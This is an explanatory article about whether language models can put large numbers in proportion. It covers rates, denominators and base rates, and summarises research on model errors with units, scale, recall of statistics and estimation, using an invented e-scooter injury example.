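# Can language models put big numbers in proportion? Denominators, base rates and orders of magnitude

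## What it means to put a number in proportion

Putting a number in proportion means setting it beside a total, a rate or a comparison that makes its size clear. A report that e-scooters injured 1,200 people in a year is easier to judge if the reader also knows how many people live in the country, how many e-scooter trips they took, and how many people other vehicles injured. Epidemiologists and statisticians make such comparisons professionally, but many people now ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The arithmetic is mostly easy. It is harder for the model to supply the fact that the question usually leaves out and to choose a comparison that suits what the person wants to know.

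### Numerators, denominators and rates

The glossary of *Principles of Epidemiology in Public Health Practice, Third Edition*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), defines the numerator as the upper part of a fraction and the denominator as the lower part. For a figure in the news, the numerator is the reported count, such as the number of people injured, and the denominator is the total that the count comes from, such as all people or all trips. A rate is the numerator divided by a stated denominator.

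That division often gives an awkward decimal, so people multiply it by a round number. In an example from the CDC, US health authorities recorded 44,232 new AIDS cases in 2003 in a population of 290,809,777. Dividing gives about 0.0001521, and multiplying by 100,000 gives 15.21 new cases per 100,000 people. The multiplier only moves the decimal point, so 152.1 per million is the same rate.

Some epidemiologists reserve "rate" for events per unit of time in a defined population. Others also use it for a plain proportion, such as the share of picnic guests who fell ill. The advantage of using it more loosely, for any count over a stated denominator, is that it then covers injuries per trip.

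A base rate is how common something is in a group, before considering evidence about a particular case. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so an estimate 100 times too large is off by two orders of magnitude.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. In a country with a constant population of 60 million, e-scooters injured 600 people over 10 million trips two years ago and 1,200 people over 40 million trips last year. Bicycles injured 9,000 people over 600 million trips last year.

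| | Injured | Trips | Per 100,000 people | Per 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-scooters, year before | 600 | 10 million | 1 | 6 |
| E-scooters, last year | 1,200 | 40 million | 2 | 3 |
| Bicycles, last year | 9,000 | 600 million | 15 | 1.5 |

E-scooter injuries doubled, as did injuries per person, but injuries per trip halved. Bicycles injured seven and a half times as many people as e-scooters, but a bicycle trip was half as likely to end in an injury. All of these statements are true. A health minister who wants to know how much harm e-scooters do to the country should divide injuries by population, while somebody deciding whether to ride one to work should divide by trips, or perhaps by kilometres if the trips differ in length.

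A rate per person also depends on which people are counted. The CDC advises limiting the denominator to the population at risk, meaning people who could be counted in the numerator, which excludes men for ovarian cancer. Most of the 60 million people in the example may never ride an e-scooter. If only 3 million ride one, the rate is 40 per 100,000 riders, 20 times the rate of 2 per 100,000 for the whole population.

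There are also questions for which the raw count is the right thing to look at. Suppose a doctor knows only that a patient fell off either an e-scooter or a bicycle last year. Cyclists make up 9,000 of the 10,200 people whom the two vehicles injured, so the base rate puts the chance of a bicycle at 88%. The lower risk of each bicycle trip does not change this, because people took fifteen times as many of them. (Giving such a figure too little weight, because the details of a case seem to point elsewhere, is base-rate neglect.)

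### How the same problem looks with real data

Crashes can rise while risk falls outside invented examples too. The International Transport Forum's *Safer Micromobility*, a review by an intergovernmental transport body, illustrates the effect with 5 crashes in 60 trips, followed by 8 crashes in 120 trips. Crashes go up by 60% and the risk per trip goes down by 20%. Its data for shared e-scooters in Europe show casualties needing medical treatment falling by about 26% per million trips between 2021 and 2022. The average hides a lot of variation: the United Kingdom went from 31.9 to 20.6 per million trips, and Switzerland doubled, from 2.2 to 4.4. (The invented rate of 3 per 100,000 trips is 30 per million, so it is on the high side but not absurd.)

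Comparisons with bicycles are less consistent. According to the International Transport Forum, operators report that e-scooters in their fleets are 32% less risky than e-bikes, while other studies put the risk of e-scooters at up to four times that of bicycles. Different vehicles, riders and patterns of use may account for some of this. A team at Chalmers University of Technology tried to control for such differences with rental data from seven European cities. Air Quality News' *E-bikes carry a much greater crash risk than e-scooters* reports that the team counted 686 e-scooter crashes and 35 e-bike crashes, but that the risk of injury was over eight times higher on the e-bikes after adjusting for distance travelled. With so few e-bike crashes, the size of the gap is uncertain, and it may not be the same for privately owned vehicles.

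Sometimes nobody has a good denominator. Police in Great Britain recorded 1,390 casualties in collisions involving e-scooters in 2024. The UK Department for Transport publishes the counts in *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2025) but gives no casualty rate, because it lacks robust data on e-scooter trips or mileage. Its travel survey has included e-scooters since 2021 but has picked up too few trips to be useful. A careful answer to "how dangerous are e-scooters in Britain?" would have to mention the missing data, or make an estimate and label it as one.

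A rate can be more misleading when readers mistake its denominator for another. In August 2026 V2 Radio ran the headline *E-scooters 'three times riskier than motorcycles and bikes for traumatic injuries'* (2026). The story was based on a study by David Bodansky and colleagues of 15,247 patients in England and Wales with moderate to severe injuries, summarised in Nature Asia's *E-scooter riders face higher brain and organ injury risk than motorcyclists* (2026). The study found traumatic brain injuries 3.5 times as often in adult e-scooter riders as in motorcyclists, but the denominator is people who were already seriously hurt. Tsang (2026), in *Severe e-scooter crashes result in higher rates of traumatic brain injuries*, points out that the researchers had no comparable data on journeys or distance for motorcyclists and cyclists, so the study cannot show that an e-scooter journey is three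 times as risky. Raw counts from the same study would give the opposite impression, since the patients included 7,027 motorcyclists and 580 e-scooter riders, a ratio of about twelve to one.

The numerator needs the same care as the denominator. The second part of that study covered about 23,000 incidents on rented e-scooters over 33 million journeys and 78 million kilometres. This works out at roughly 70 incidents per 100,000 journeys, or 30 per 100,000 kilometres. The incidents were self-reported and include near-misses, which helps explain why both rates look very high beside the invented 3 per 100,000 trips.

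### When is a figure alarming?

A correct rate does not settle whether people should worry. In the invented example, last year's 3 injuries per 100,000 e-scooter trips is reassuring compared with 6 the year before, but a little worrying compared with 1.5 for bicycles. Whoever picks the comparison therefore has much of the influence over what readers conclude. A fair answer would probably give both, because the trend matters to a city reviewing its e-scooter rules and the comparison with bicycles matters to a traveller choosing between the two.

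"Injured" also covers everything from a grazed knee to a fractured skull. The International Transport Forum classes 56–70% of e-scooter casualties as minor, 8–13% as severe and under 1% as deaths. It is concerned about a recent rise in severe injuries, even though overall risk is falling. The two trends are compatible. Suppose 5% of the invented injuries were severe in the first year and 15% in the second. There would be 30 severe injuries over 10 million trips, then 180 over 40 million. The rate of severe injuries would rise by half, from 0.3 to 0.45 per 100,000 trips, while the rate of all injuries halved.

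Queen Mary University of London's *E-scooter riders likely to be more seriously injured than cyclists* has a real example in which comparing injuries by frequency gives a different result from comparing them by severity. Cyclists had about nine times as many significant injuries as e-scooter riders, but bicycle use in the UK is probably at least nine times as great, which would remove most or all of the apparent difference. (The university's text calls the ninefold figure a "rate", but the comparison makes sense only as a count.) Among the patients, 28% of e-scooter riders had severe or critical head injuries, against 15% of cyclists, a difference that comparing frequency alone would miss.

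### The steps a model has to complete

Answering "is 1,200 injuries a lot?" involves a chain of smaller tasks:

1. **Read the figure and its unit.** The count is 1,200 people, injured and not killed, in one year. Reading "million" as "billion" at this point costs three orders of magnitude.
2. **Recall or estimate the denominator.** The question does not mention the 40 million trips. The model has to remember the total, look it up, or build a rough figure from quantities that are easier to guess, which is known as a Fermi estimate.
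3. **Divide.** 1,200 ÷ 40,000,000 = 0.00003, or 3 per 100,000 trips.
4. **Compare.** The other rate needs the same denominator and the same kind of harm, such as 1.5 injuries per 100,000 bicycle trips.
5. **Say what follows.** For instance: an e-scooter trip is about twice as likely to injure someone as a bicycle trip, the chance is small for both, and it has halved in a year.

An early mistake can make the verdict wrong even if every later step is correct. If a model recalls 400 million trips instead of 40 million, correct division will give 0.3 per 100,000, and sound logic will then lead it to conclude that e-scooters are five times safer than bicycles. A model may also have the right rate and still base its verdict on the large count, which is denominator neglect. A test that scores only the final verdict cannot show whether a model needs better information or needs to make better use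 of the information it has.

### Direct answers, reasoning mode and search

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, selects one (often the most likely), adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. The parameters also store whatever the model can recall about populations or trip totals. In a direct answer, the model must give the rate immediately, so it has to do any recalling and dividing within the computation for a few tokens. In reasoning mode, it first writes out intermediate steps, which it can then use when computing later tokens. With web search, it can fetch the trip total from a page, so it need not have stored it. The same model can fail in one of these settings and succeed in another, so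 a result from one does not carry over to the others.

Writing out steps helps language models recall facts as well as divide. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) put factual questions to Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off and search disabled. Most of the questions didn't require step-by-step logic, but all three models still did better with reasoning on. With repeated attempts, they also reached answers that they almost never reached without it. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." over and over, its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2%. Most of the rest of the benefit came from related facts that the model wrote down before answering.

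*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) similarly distinguishes facts that a model has never stored from facts that it has stored but cannot produce directly. A model that gives a wrong population in a direct answer may therefore still have the right one stored. However, the facts a model writes while reasoning can be false. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning containing invented facts was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. This is a hazard when a denominator is missing, because a made-up total number of trips looks much like a remembered one.

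Language models sometimes reason in their replies even when told to give only an answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) to give only the final answer and never show working. The models still wrote long replies about a third of the time. Many of these contained reasoning, though some only restated the question. To prevent this, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 tokens. They also tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode off on 398 competition mathematics problems. Asking it to reason step by step improved accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over answers it gave when simply told to give only the final answer, and by 16.0 points over answers cut short in this way. An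 experiment that only asks for "just the number" may therefore include reasoning that the experimenter meant to exclude.

Ariel and colleagues also note that users can no longer turn off reasoning in the current flagship models of three leading developers. Evidence about direct answers therefore comes largely from open-weight or older models, and it may be a poor guide to what a person gets from a flagship chatbot today.

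Search also needs its own test. *MemoBrain* (2026) lists models that work without retrieval separately from systems that can use a search tool. QwQ-32B, working alone, averaged only 4.0 out of 100 on WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about the contents of websites. A score like that mostly reflects missing information rather than how well the model reasons. Search can supply the information, but the model then has to check what the figure on the page counts and what it is divided by. A model that stopped at the "three times riskier" headline would have the wrong denominator, even though the number and the source were real.

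## Reading large numbers and converting units

Models sometimes fail at the first step, reading the figure and its unit. One way to find such errors is to give a model the same problem several times, changing only the notation.

### One quantity in several notations

Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, generated 3,600 short word problems with exact answers and restated them using fractions, percentages, number words, scientific notation or other units. For example, 0.5 became 1/2, 12 became "twelve", 8,230 became 8.23 × 10³ and 2 metres became 200 centimetres. Each of the five kinds of restatement covered 1,000 problems, so there were 8,600 prompts including the standard wordings.

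The five open-weight systems were Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B at two levels of compression, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4. Reasoning mode was off except in GPT-OSS-20B, where it can't be turned off and was set to low. The systems solved 96.9% to 99.6% of the problems in the standard wording, but 84.8% to 98.1% in every wording they were given. Number words caused almost no trouble, but they only ranged from "two" to "twelve", so this is little evidence of how the systems handle "million" and "billion".

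Mistral Small 4 had by far the most trouble with units. It scored 98.0% on 1,000 problems in their standard wording and 69.9% on the same problems in converted units. Of its 301 errors on the converted problems, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. In one problem, the model had to give the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres each. It correctly multiplied to get 3,630 centimetres, but then answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3.

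The other systems scored at least 97.1% on converted units. Mistral Small 4 may have scored lower partly because its replies were so short. Its median reply to these problems was 11 tokens long, against 168 to 205 for the Qwen systems, which evidently included some working in their replies even with reasoning mode off. Ariel and colleagues had to suppress working of this kind. Atta-Duncan did not test whether longer replies would have helped Mistral.

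Many of the apparent failures on scientific notation were grading errors rather than arithmetic errors by the models. The program that read the answers accepted 1.494e4 but rejected 1.494 × 10⁴, although the prompt had only asked for a "number". Fixing this raised the models' scores on these problems from between 0.5% and 34.7% to between 88.6% and 99.6%. Most of Qwen3.5-9B's remaining failures were replies that hit the length limit. The program did accept the carpenter's "3630 meters", because it is a number followed by a unit.

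Asking a question in two notations and treating disagreement as a warning was a poor way to find errors when Atta-Duncan tried it on 120 of the problems. Models rarely gave the same wrong answer in every wording, but only one of 122 warnings pointed to a real error. The models made very few errors on those problems, so the ratio might be better on harder ones.

### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found that small models seem to compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m by a cruder method than converting 110 cm to 1.1 m. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion, all answering without written reasoning. Accuracy was high when the two quantities were far apart and dropped sharply when they were close.

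When comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m, the numerals suggest that the first length is greater, while the units suggest the second. The numeral 110 is about 92 times as large as 1.2, but a metre is 100 times as long as a centimetre, so 1.2 m is longer. In base-10 logarithms, these ratios are 1.96 and 2.00, a difference of only 0.04. A model that registers only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger does not have enough information to determine which length is greater.

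Sasaki and colleagues first checked which features best predicted a model's preference. When Qwen3-4B-Base compared two metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, which side had the larger numeral and which had the larger unit explained 76% of the variation in its preference. The two lengths converted to a common scale explained under 4%.

The researchers also intervened on the model's internal activations to test whether it uses these cues, since prediction alone doesn't show that. They trained a method to find one part of the activations that tracked the difference between the numerals and another that tracked the difference between the units, then replaced those parts with the corresponding parts from other questions.

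Suppose the original question is "5 m or 3 m?", where the first length is larger. The numeral difference is then replaced with the one from "2 cm or 400 cm?" (−2.30), and the unit difference with the one from "7 m or 9 cm?" (+2.00). These sum to −0.30, so if the model combines the two differences, it should choose the second length. Replacing the numeral and unit differences steered answers in the predicted direction more reliably than replacing the lengths converted to a common scale, or the individual numerals and units. The other replacements still worked better than chance, so the models appear to represent the converted lengths to some extent.

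This is decent evidence about how small models answer without reasoning first. It doesn't rule out other mechanisms, and it may not apply to reasoning mode, where a model can write "110 cm = 1.1 m" before it answers. A comparison such as "900 million or 1.2 billion" has the same structure, but Sasaki and colleagues tested only lengths and masses.

### When the unit is somewhere else in the document

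In official documents, the unit often appears far from the number. *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) examined the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat, which give some tables in lakh (100,000) and others in crore (10 million). The heading that gives the unit is typically 13 lines above a figure, and at most 143. Search tools commonly cut documents into pieces and pass only a few to the model. When the pieces were 800 characters long, 67.4% of those containing table figures had no unit, so a model would have to guess between two readings that differ by a factor of 100. With 2,000-character pieces, the share without a unit was 18.0%, and it fell to 0.3% when each piece also included the heading.

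Converting the PDF to text also introduced errors. In one table the decimal point moved into the cell below, so an interest rate of 11.00% became 1100. Such errors affected only about 0.09% of the rows with numbers, but someone reading the converted text could detect the missing point only by noticing that the rate is absurd.

Small models also make scale errors when their input includes the right page. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten open-weight models of 7 to 21 billion parameters on 1,000 questions about US company filings. The models had to name the page and quote the passage containing the number, and a program checked the quotation. With reasoning mode off (or set to low for gpt-oss-20b), the models gave 944 wrong answers that passed every check, and 57% of these had the wrong scale or unit. The quoted digits did appear in the filings, but the program did not check whether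 the table was in thousands or millions.

In all five ranked models that offered it, reasoning mode reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the check, for instance from 110 to 61 in GLM-4.6V-Flash. Telling a model that its answer had failed the check and asking again did not reduce that number, and in some models increased it, because the model found a line that contained its wrong value.

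### A unit that changes halfway through

Written reasoning has its own weakness because later steps build on earlier ones. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models partly finished solutions to school mathematics problems in which a unit had been switched. In one problem, Larry jogs for 30 minutes on each of 8 days, and the question asks for the total in hours. The original solution continued with 240 minutes, and the altered one with 14,400 seconds. The altered value is correct, but the next step divides by 60 to get hours, which works only if the value is in minutes.

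Average accuracy over 100 problems fell from 94.8% to 86.2%. The damage varied a lot between models:

| Model | Original solution | Unit switched |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 83% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 77% |
| GPT 5.2 | 99% | 91% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98% |

In one problem, GPT-4o-mini continued its calculation from a value in seconds and answered 9,600 seconds, although the question asked for minutes. In another problem, where a value appeared as 10,800 seconds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the inconsistency and went back to 180 minutes.

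These results probably overstate the problem. Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that many of the questions do not specify a unit for the answer, so a correct reply in seconds may be scored as an error. With only 100 problems, only the drops for Ministral 3B and GPT-4o-mini were statistically significant, and the one for GPT-4o-mini only at the 90% level.

### Currencies, pounds and kilometres

A model may give a fact correctly in one unit but fail to give it in another. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked seven open-weight models for GDP per person, food prices and distances between cities. The models, all now old, came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Aya Expanse families. Bui and colleagues first recorded which unit each model used by default, then asked for the same facts in other units, including 112 currencies and traditional measures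 such as the Chinese li.

The score is 100 minus the average percentage error, so a score of 75 means estimates were off by about 25% on average. The table shows the average for the three models with at least 70 billion parameters. Changes are relative to the score in the default unit, so a change of −72% lowers a score of 74.7 to about 21.

| Default unit | Score in default unit | Other units, direct answer | Other units, step by step |
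|---|---|---|---|
| US dollars (GDP) | 74.7 | −72% | +1% |
| Kilograms (food prices) | 54.3 | −59% | −8% |
| Pounds (food prices) | 75.6 | −29% | −9% |
| Kilometres (distances) | 72.8 | −58% | −4% |
| Miles (distances) | 92.5 | −73% | −8% |

Step-by-step reasoning reversed most of the drop in these large models' scores, at roughly three to four times the cost per answer. For currencies, it helped because the models usually started from the dollar figure and converted it, as their written steps show. The four smaller models gained much less. With reasoning, their scores for other currencies were still 44% below their dollar scores, compared with 77% below without it.

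Unfamiliar units account for much of the loss. On distances outside the United States, Llama 3.3 70B scored only 4 points lower in miles, a familiar unit, than in kilometres. But its score on food costs fell from 57 with prices per kilogram to 29 with prices per pound, although pounds are also familiar.

These scores do not measure conversion alone. A question about GDP in Vietnamese dong requires an exchange rate as well as a GDP figure, so the errors reflect recall as well as conversion, and perhaps a general tendency for estimates to fall toward middling magnitudes. The score is also zero for any error of 100% or more, whether the estimate is twice the true value or a thousand times too high.

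### Translating 万 and 亿

English has a new word for every three zeros: thousand, million, billion. Chinese has one for every four. The unit 万 (wàn) is 10,000 and 亿 (yì) is 100 million, so a translator has to move the decimal point as well as replace the word:

- 5000万 = 5,000 × 10,000 = 50 million
- 1000亿 = 1,000 × 100 million = 100 billion
- 3500亿 = 3,500 × 100 million = 350 billion

In *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked several models to translate a sentence that gave these three amounts as a company's profit, revenue and assets. Llama 3.1 8B translated the revenue as $10 billion and the assets as $35 billion, both ten times too low. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B got the revenue right but translated the assets as $3.5 trillion, ten times too high. Someone reading only the English version would have no reason to doubt any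 of these figures.

Across nine open models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, translations of large units were correct 81.9% of the time from English into Chinese and 78.0% in the other direction. GLM-4-9B-Chat scored 94.9% and 98.9%. Tang and colleagues then tried three remedies on the weaker models. Stating the conversion rules in the prompt or asking for step-by-step work usually raised accuracy by a few points. Accuracy improved much more when a model extracted the pairs of numbers and ordinary code checked and corrected them. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on translations into Chinese from 74.3% to 95.6%, and all three models tested this way scored between 93.2% and 96.3%.

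But using code does not always help. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, tried a similar correction step between English and German, which swap the roles of the comma and the point in numbers. German readers take 123.456 to mean 123,456 in English notation, so leaving an English decimal unchanged produces a thousandfold error. Across times, dates and numbers, five small models averaged 50.3% when they translated directly and only 26.9% after correction by code. This is probably because the code found values by pattern matching and converted them with a module designed for dates, whereas Tang and colleagues used packages written for Chinese and English numbers.

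### Converting once, in code

Physicists who collect published limits on dark matter have had to deal with much larger conversion errors. Papers usually present a limit as a curve, but they do not all plot the same quantity. One may plot *g*, the strength of a hypothetical particle's interaction with ordinary matter, and another may plot *g*², so the physicists have to convert all the curves to one scale.

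Yuan and Ramanathan (2026), in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, built a system in which a language model reads the curves. At first, both the model and the program behind it could take the square root of *g*². Sometimes both did and sometimes neither did, and correctly read values ended up wrong by about eight orders of magnitude. Their remedy has three parts:

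1. The model copies the values exactly as plotted and states which quantity they represent.
2. A program converts them once, using formulas that the researchers have reviewed.
3. The program checks whether the values have a plausible magnitude for the stated quantity.

The last check is needed because a model can still convert the values itself and leave the old label on them. The couplings are tiny, and their squares are much smaller still, so if values labelled *g*² are in the normal range for *g*, the program doesn't take another square root. When only the program was allowed to convert values, the error for one paper fell from eight orders of magnitude to a log error of 0.04, or about 10%. (These examples used Claude Opus 4.8.) A magnitude check has to allow a wide range, so it catches a missing factor of a million but not a missing factor of two.

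Yuan and Ramanathan also let Claude Fable 5 work as an agent that could choose how to read each paper, write its own conversion code and compare the result with values in the text. The agent extracted 52.6% of eligible curves to an acceptable standard, against 20.9% for the same model in the fixed procedure. It was also better at reading figures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better conversion. Still, the result suggests that a strong model can choose the formula itself, so long as it runs the conversion as code and checks the result.

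### A thousandfold error about water

People make unit errors too, and a plausibility check would have caught a prominent one. In her book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a proposed Google data centre in Cerrillos, Chile, could use "more than one thousand times" as much water as the town's entire population (Undark, 2025). Hao (2025) has since published a correction, explaining that she had relied on a Chilean government document that labelled the town's water use as litres when the figures were in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres.

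Google's environmental report allowed for 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. The people of Cerrillos used about 5.10 billion litres in 2019, so the correct ratio is 1.045. Using the wrong unit gives 5.10 million litres for the town and a ratio of 1,045.

Dividing by the population shows the error. Cerrillos has roughly 88,000 residents, so 5.10 million litres a year would be about 0.16 litres per person per day, less than a glass of water for drinking, cooking and washing combined. The corrected figure gives about 159 litres. Hao accepts the criticism that a sense check would have prevented the error. Her division was correct, but the source document had the wrong unit, so quoting it verbatim would not have helped. A language model that copied the figure exactly would have passed all of Nandula's checks.

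Fixing the unit did not end the disagreement. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Andy Masley, who spotted the error, puts the centre's use at about 0.22 times the town's. Hao's ratio of 1.045 uses the maximum that Google could draw, and she declined to discount it because there is no strong scientific consensus on how large the discount should be. Both ratios are plausible, so a sanity check can't rule out either. A planner deciding whether to grant the permit has reason to look at the maximum, but predicting how much water the centre would probably use requires an estimate of its normal operation.

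## Recalling the denominator: what models know about populations and rates

Dividing by the population exposed the error about Cerrillos, but that requires knowing that roughly 88,000 people live there. Headlines often leave such totals out, so a model without search has to recall them from its parameters. Models seem to recall official statistics much less well than other facts about the same countries.

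### Leaders and landmarks, but not fertility rates

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models know official statistics about Nigeria. Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health, such as fertility rates, survey findings and census methods. Each question exists in five languages (English, Nigerian Pidgin, Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa) and has official answers for three countries (Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States), which makes 1,500 items per model.

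The researchers told eight models to reply with only the answer and gave them no documents to consult. In English, the models averaged 49.2% on questions about the United Kingdom, 50.2% on the United States and 20.1% on Nigeria. The three strongest, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored between 66% and 79% on the British and American questions, but no model exceeded 31% on Nigeria in any language. Language made a smaller difference than country. Asking about Nigeria in Yorùbá instead of English lowered scores by 9 points, and letting the models answer Yorùbá questions in English recovered less than 2 of those points.

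Afolabi and colleagues then built an English question set for each of the 54 African countries. They took the statistics directly from databases of the World Bank and the Demographic and Health Surveys, so no model could introduce a false answer into the key. Claude Opus 5 did extremely well on everything except the statistics:

| Subject | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 689 | 95.8% |
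| Politics | 642 | 97.7% |
| Statistics | 5,358 | 26.0% |

The model recalled capitals, leaders and landmarks, but few figures for fertility, mortality and the economy. Its overall score ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco.

Afolabi and colleagues think the explanation is how the statistics are published. All the figures are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, while the text used to train models is mostly running prose. A president's name appears in many sentences, worded in different ways, whereas a mortality rate may appear only once, in a table cell that means nothing without its row and column labels. The next survey will then replace that rate with a slightly different number.

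The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Eleven of the Nigerian questions concern the statistical system itself, such as what the abbreviation TFR (total fertility rate) stands for. Models answered 59.8% of these correctly, against 8.6% of the questions from Nigeria's 2024 health survey. But these eleven are the only Nigerian questions with non-numeric answers, so models may be bad at remembering numbers. British and American agencies publish tables too, so the format can't be the full explanation. Perhaps journalists repeat those countries' figures in prose more often. Afolabi and colleagues doubt that online prominence matters much, because the models did no better on the United States than on the United Kingdom. However, both countries may get enough coverage.

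They also argue that the age of the data is not the problem, since the score on questions about the 2006 census was only 9.2%. There were only three such questions, so this is weak evidence.

If the tables are the obstacle, giving a model the right table should help more than training it on more text. Afolabi and colleagues proposed this but did not test it.

### How wrong is a wrong answer?

The score was 26%, but some of the other 74% of recalled figures could still be useful as denominators. The grader, also a language model (Claude Opus 5), accepted 89% for 88.9% but rejected materially different figures. If a model recalled a population of 230 million for a country of 220 million, a strict grader would probably mark it wrong. Yet an injury rate calculated from that figure would be only about 4% too low. The large, older models that Bui and colleagues tested were off by about 25% on average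 when they gave GDP per person in dollars. An error of that size would fail a strict test but still give the right order of magnitude.

Smaller errors matter more when two rates are close. If one country's true rate is 10% higher than another's, a 25% error in either denominator can reverse the comparison.

The figure a model gives can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology*, Zheng, Wollsén and Rosling put multiple-choice questions to chatbots in many wordings. When asked for North America's share of the world's waste for a museum poster, Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, chose "around 42%". With another wording it chose "around 14%", which is correct. This is only one example, and with three options a model can be right by luck, but a threefold error from a change of wording is large enough to change a conclusion.

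### Averages that nobody has published

People sometimes need a rate or average for a group so specific that nobody has published it. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) contains 178 such questions, created by filtering a US health survey, a database of company finances and a collection of job advertisements. One question asks for the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and whose blood mercury falls within a given range. The researchers chose the conditions at random, so the answers are unlikely to appear in training data. A model has to estimate them from related facts, such as how weight differs between people with and without diabetes.

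The six models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B. All are now old, and none could search. Renda and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 8B from their main accuracy comparison because it misread units, which made its average error orders of magnitude larger than the others'.

Each model had to give a probability distribution, in effect a best estimate and a measure of uncertainty. The researchers judged the best estimate by comparing it with the average of a few real cases drawn from the data.

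Suppose, for example, that the true average weight of a group is 90 kg and individual weights have a standard deviation of 20 kg. The average of *n* randomly chosen people will typically miss the true value by about 0.8 × 20/√*n* kg, which is about 7 kg with 5 people, 5 kg with 10 and 3 kg with 30. If a model's distribution centres on 83 kg, its estimate is off by 7 kg, making it about as accurate as the average from weighing five people. If the distribution centres on 87 kg, the estimate is about as accurate as the average from weighing nearly thirty.

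Overall, the models' estimates were worth about five real observations. The value varied a lot between datasets, as shown by how often o4-mini came closer to the truth than samples of different sizes:

| Dataset | Beat 5 cases | Beat 10 | Beat 20 | Beat 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health survey | 74% | 60% | 47% | 38% |
| Company finances | 51% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Salaries in job advertisements | 37% | 22% | 13% | 9% |

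On health, o4-mini's estimates were usually more accurate than estimates from a sample of ten real people, but not from a sample of twenty. On salaries, they were usually less accurate than estimates from five job advertisements. On company finances, sample size hardly changed how often o4-mini was more accurate, probably because a few companies raise so much money that even a sample of thirty gives a poor estimate of the average.

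When Renda and colleagues combined o4-mini's estimates with real cases, the combination beat the real cases alone in 50% to 82% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and sample size.

The researchers also scored the whole distribution, using a measure that penalises a model for being too sure or too vague. Lower scores are better. Suppose three models all centre a bell-shaped distribution on 83 kg when the truth is 90 kg. A standard deviation of 2 kg scores 5.9, because the model is confidently wrong. A standard deviation of 8 kg scores 4.2, and one of 30 kg scores 7.7, because it hardly narrows down the answer. The tested models tended to overestimate. Their stated uncertainty was a useful guide to their accuracy on the health questions, but a less reliable one on the other two datasets.

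Renda and colleagues varied o4-mini's reasoning effort, GPT-4o's randomness, the general instructions and the way they requested the distribution, and none of these changes made much difference. This result can be consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps models recall facts. Even the most direct request for a distribution required detailed reasoning before the answer, so the experiment compared different amounts of reasoning and didn't test models without it. More reasoning also can't recover a figure that a model never encountered.

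### Believable patients, wrong rates

A model can also get a rate wrong without stating one. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four cheaper models fill in mental-health questionnaires as simulated patients from 120 demographic groups. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 produced 28,800 responses without search, and only GLM-4.7 used a reasoning mode. Keough instructed the models to answer according to how common symptoms are in each group.

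The PHQ-8 questionnaire measures depression with eight questions, each scored from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more out of 24 is the usual threshold for moderate depression. Individual simulated patients rarely looked wrong. Among those above the threshold, 97.3% met a basic diagnostic rule that requires marked low mood or loss of interest. The rule is lenient, since about 90% would have met it if the answers had been shuffled without changing each patient's total.

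The totals did look wrong. Of the simulated patients Keough could compare with a national survey, 18.2% reached the threshold, against 7.5% of real adults. Scores also clustered between 5 and 9, where 55% of simulated patients fell, compared with 15% of real adults. None of the 14,400 simulated patients in this comparison scored 20 or more. About 0.6% of real adults do, so a realistic population of that size would have included around 86.

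Differences between groups also shrank or disappeared. In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults on average. Among the simulated patients, the gap was 0.13 points in the other direction and not statistically distinguishable from zero. A researcher who used these patients to look for racial disparities in depression could wrongly conclude that there were none.

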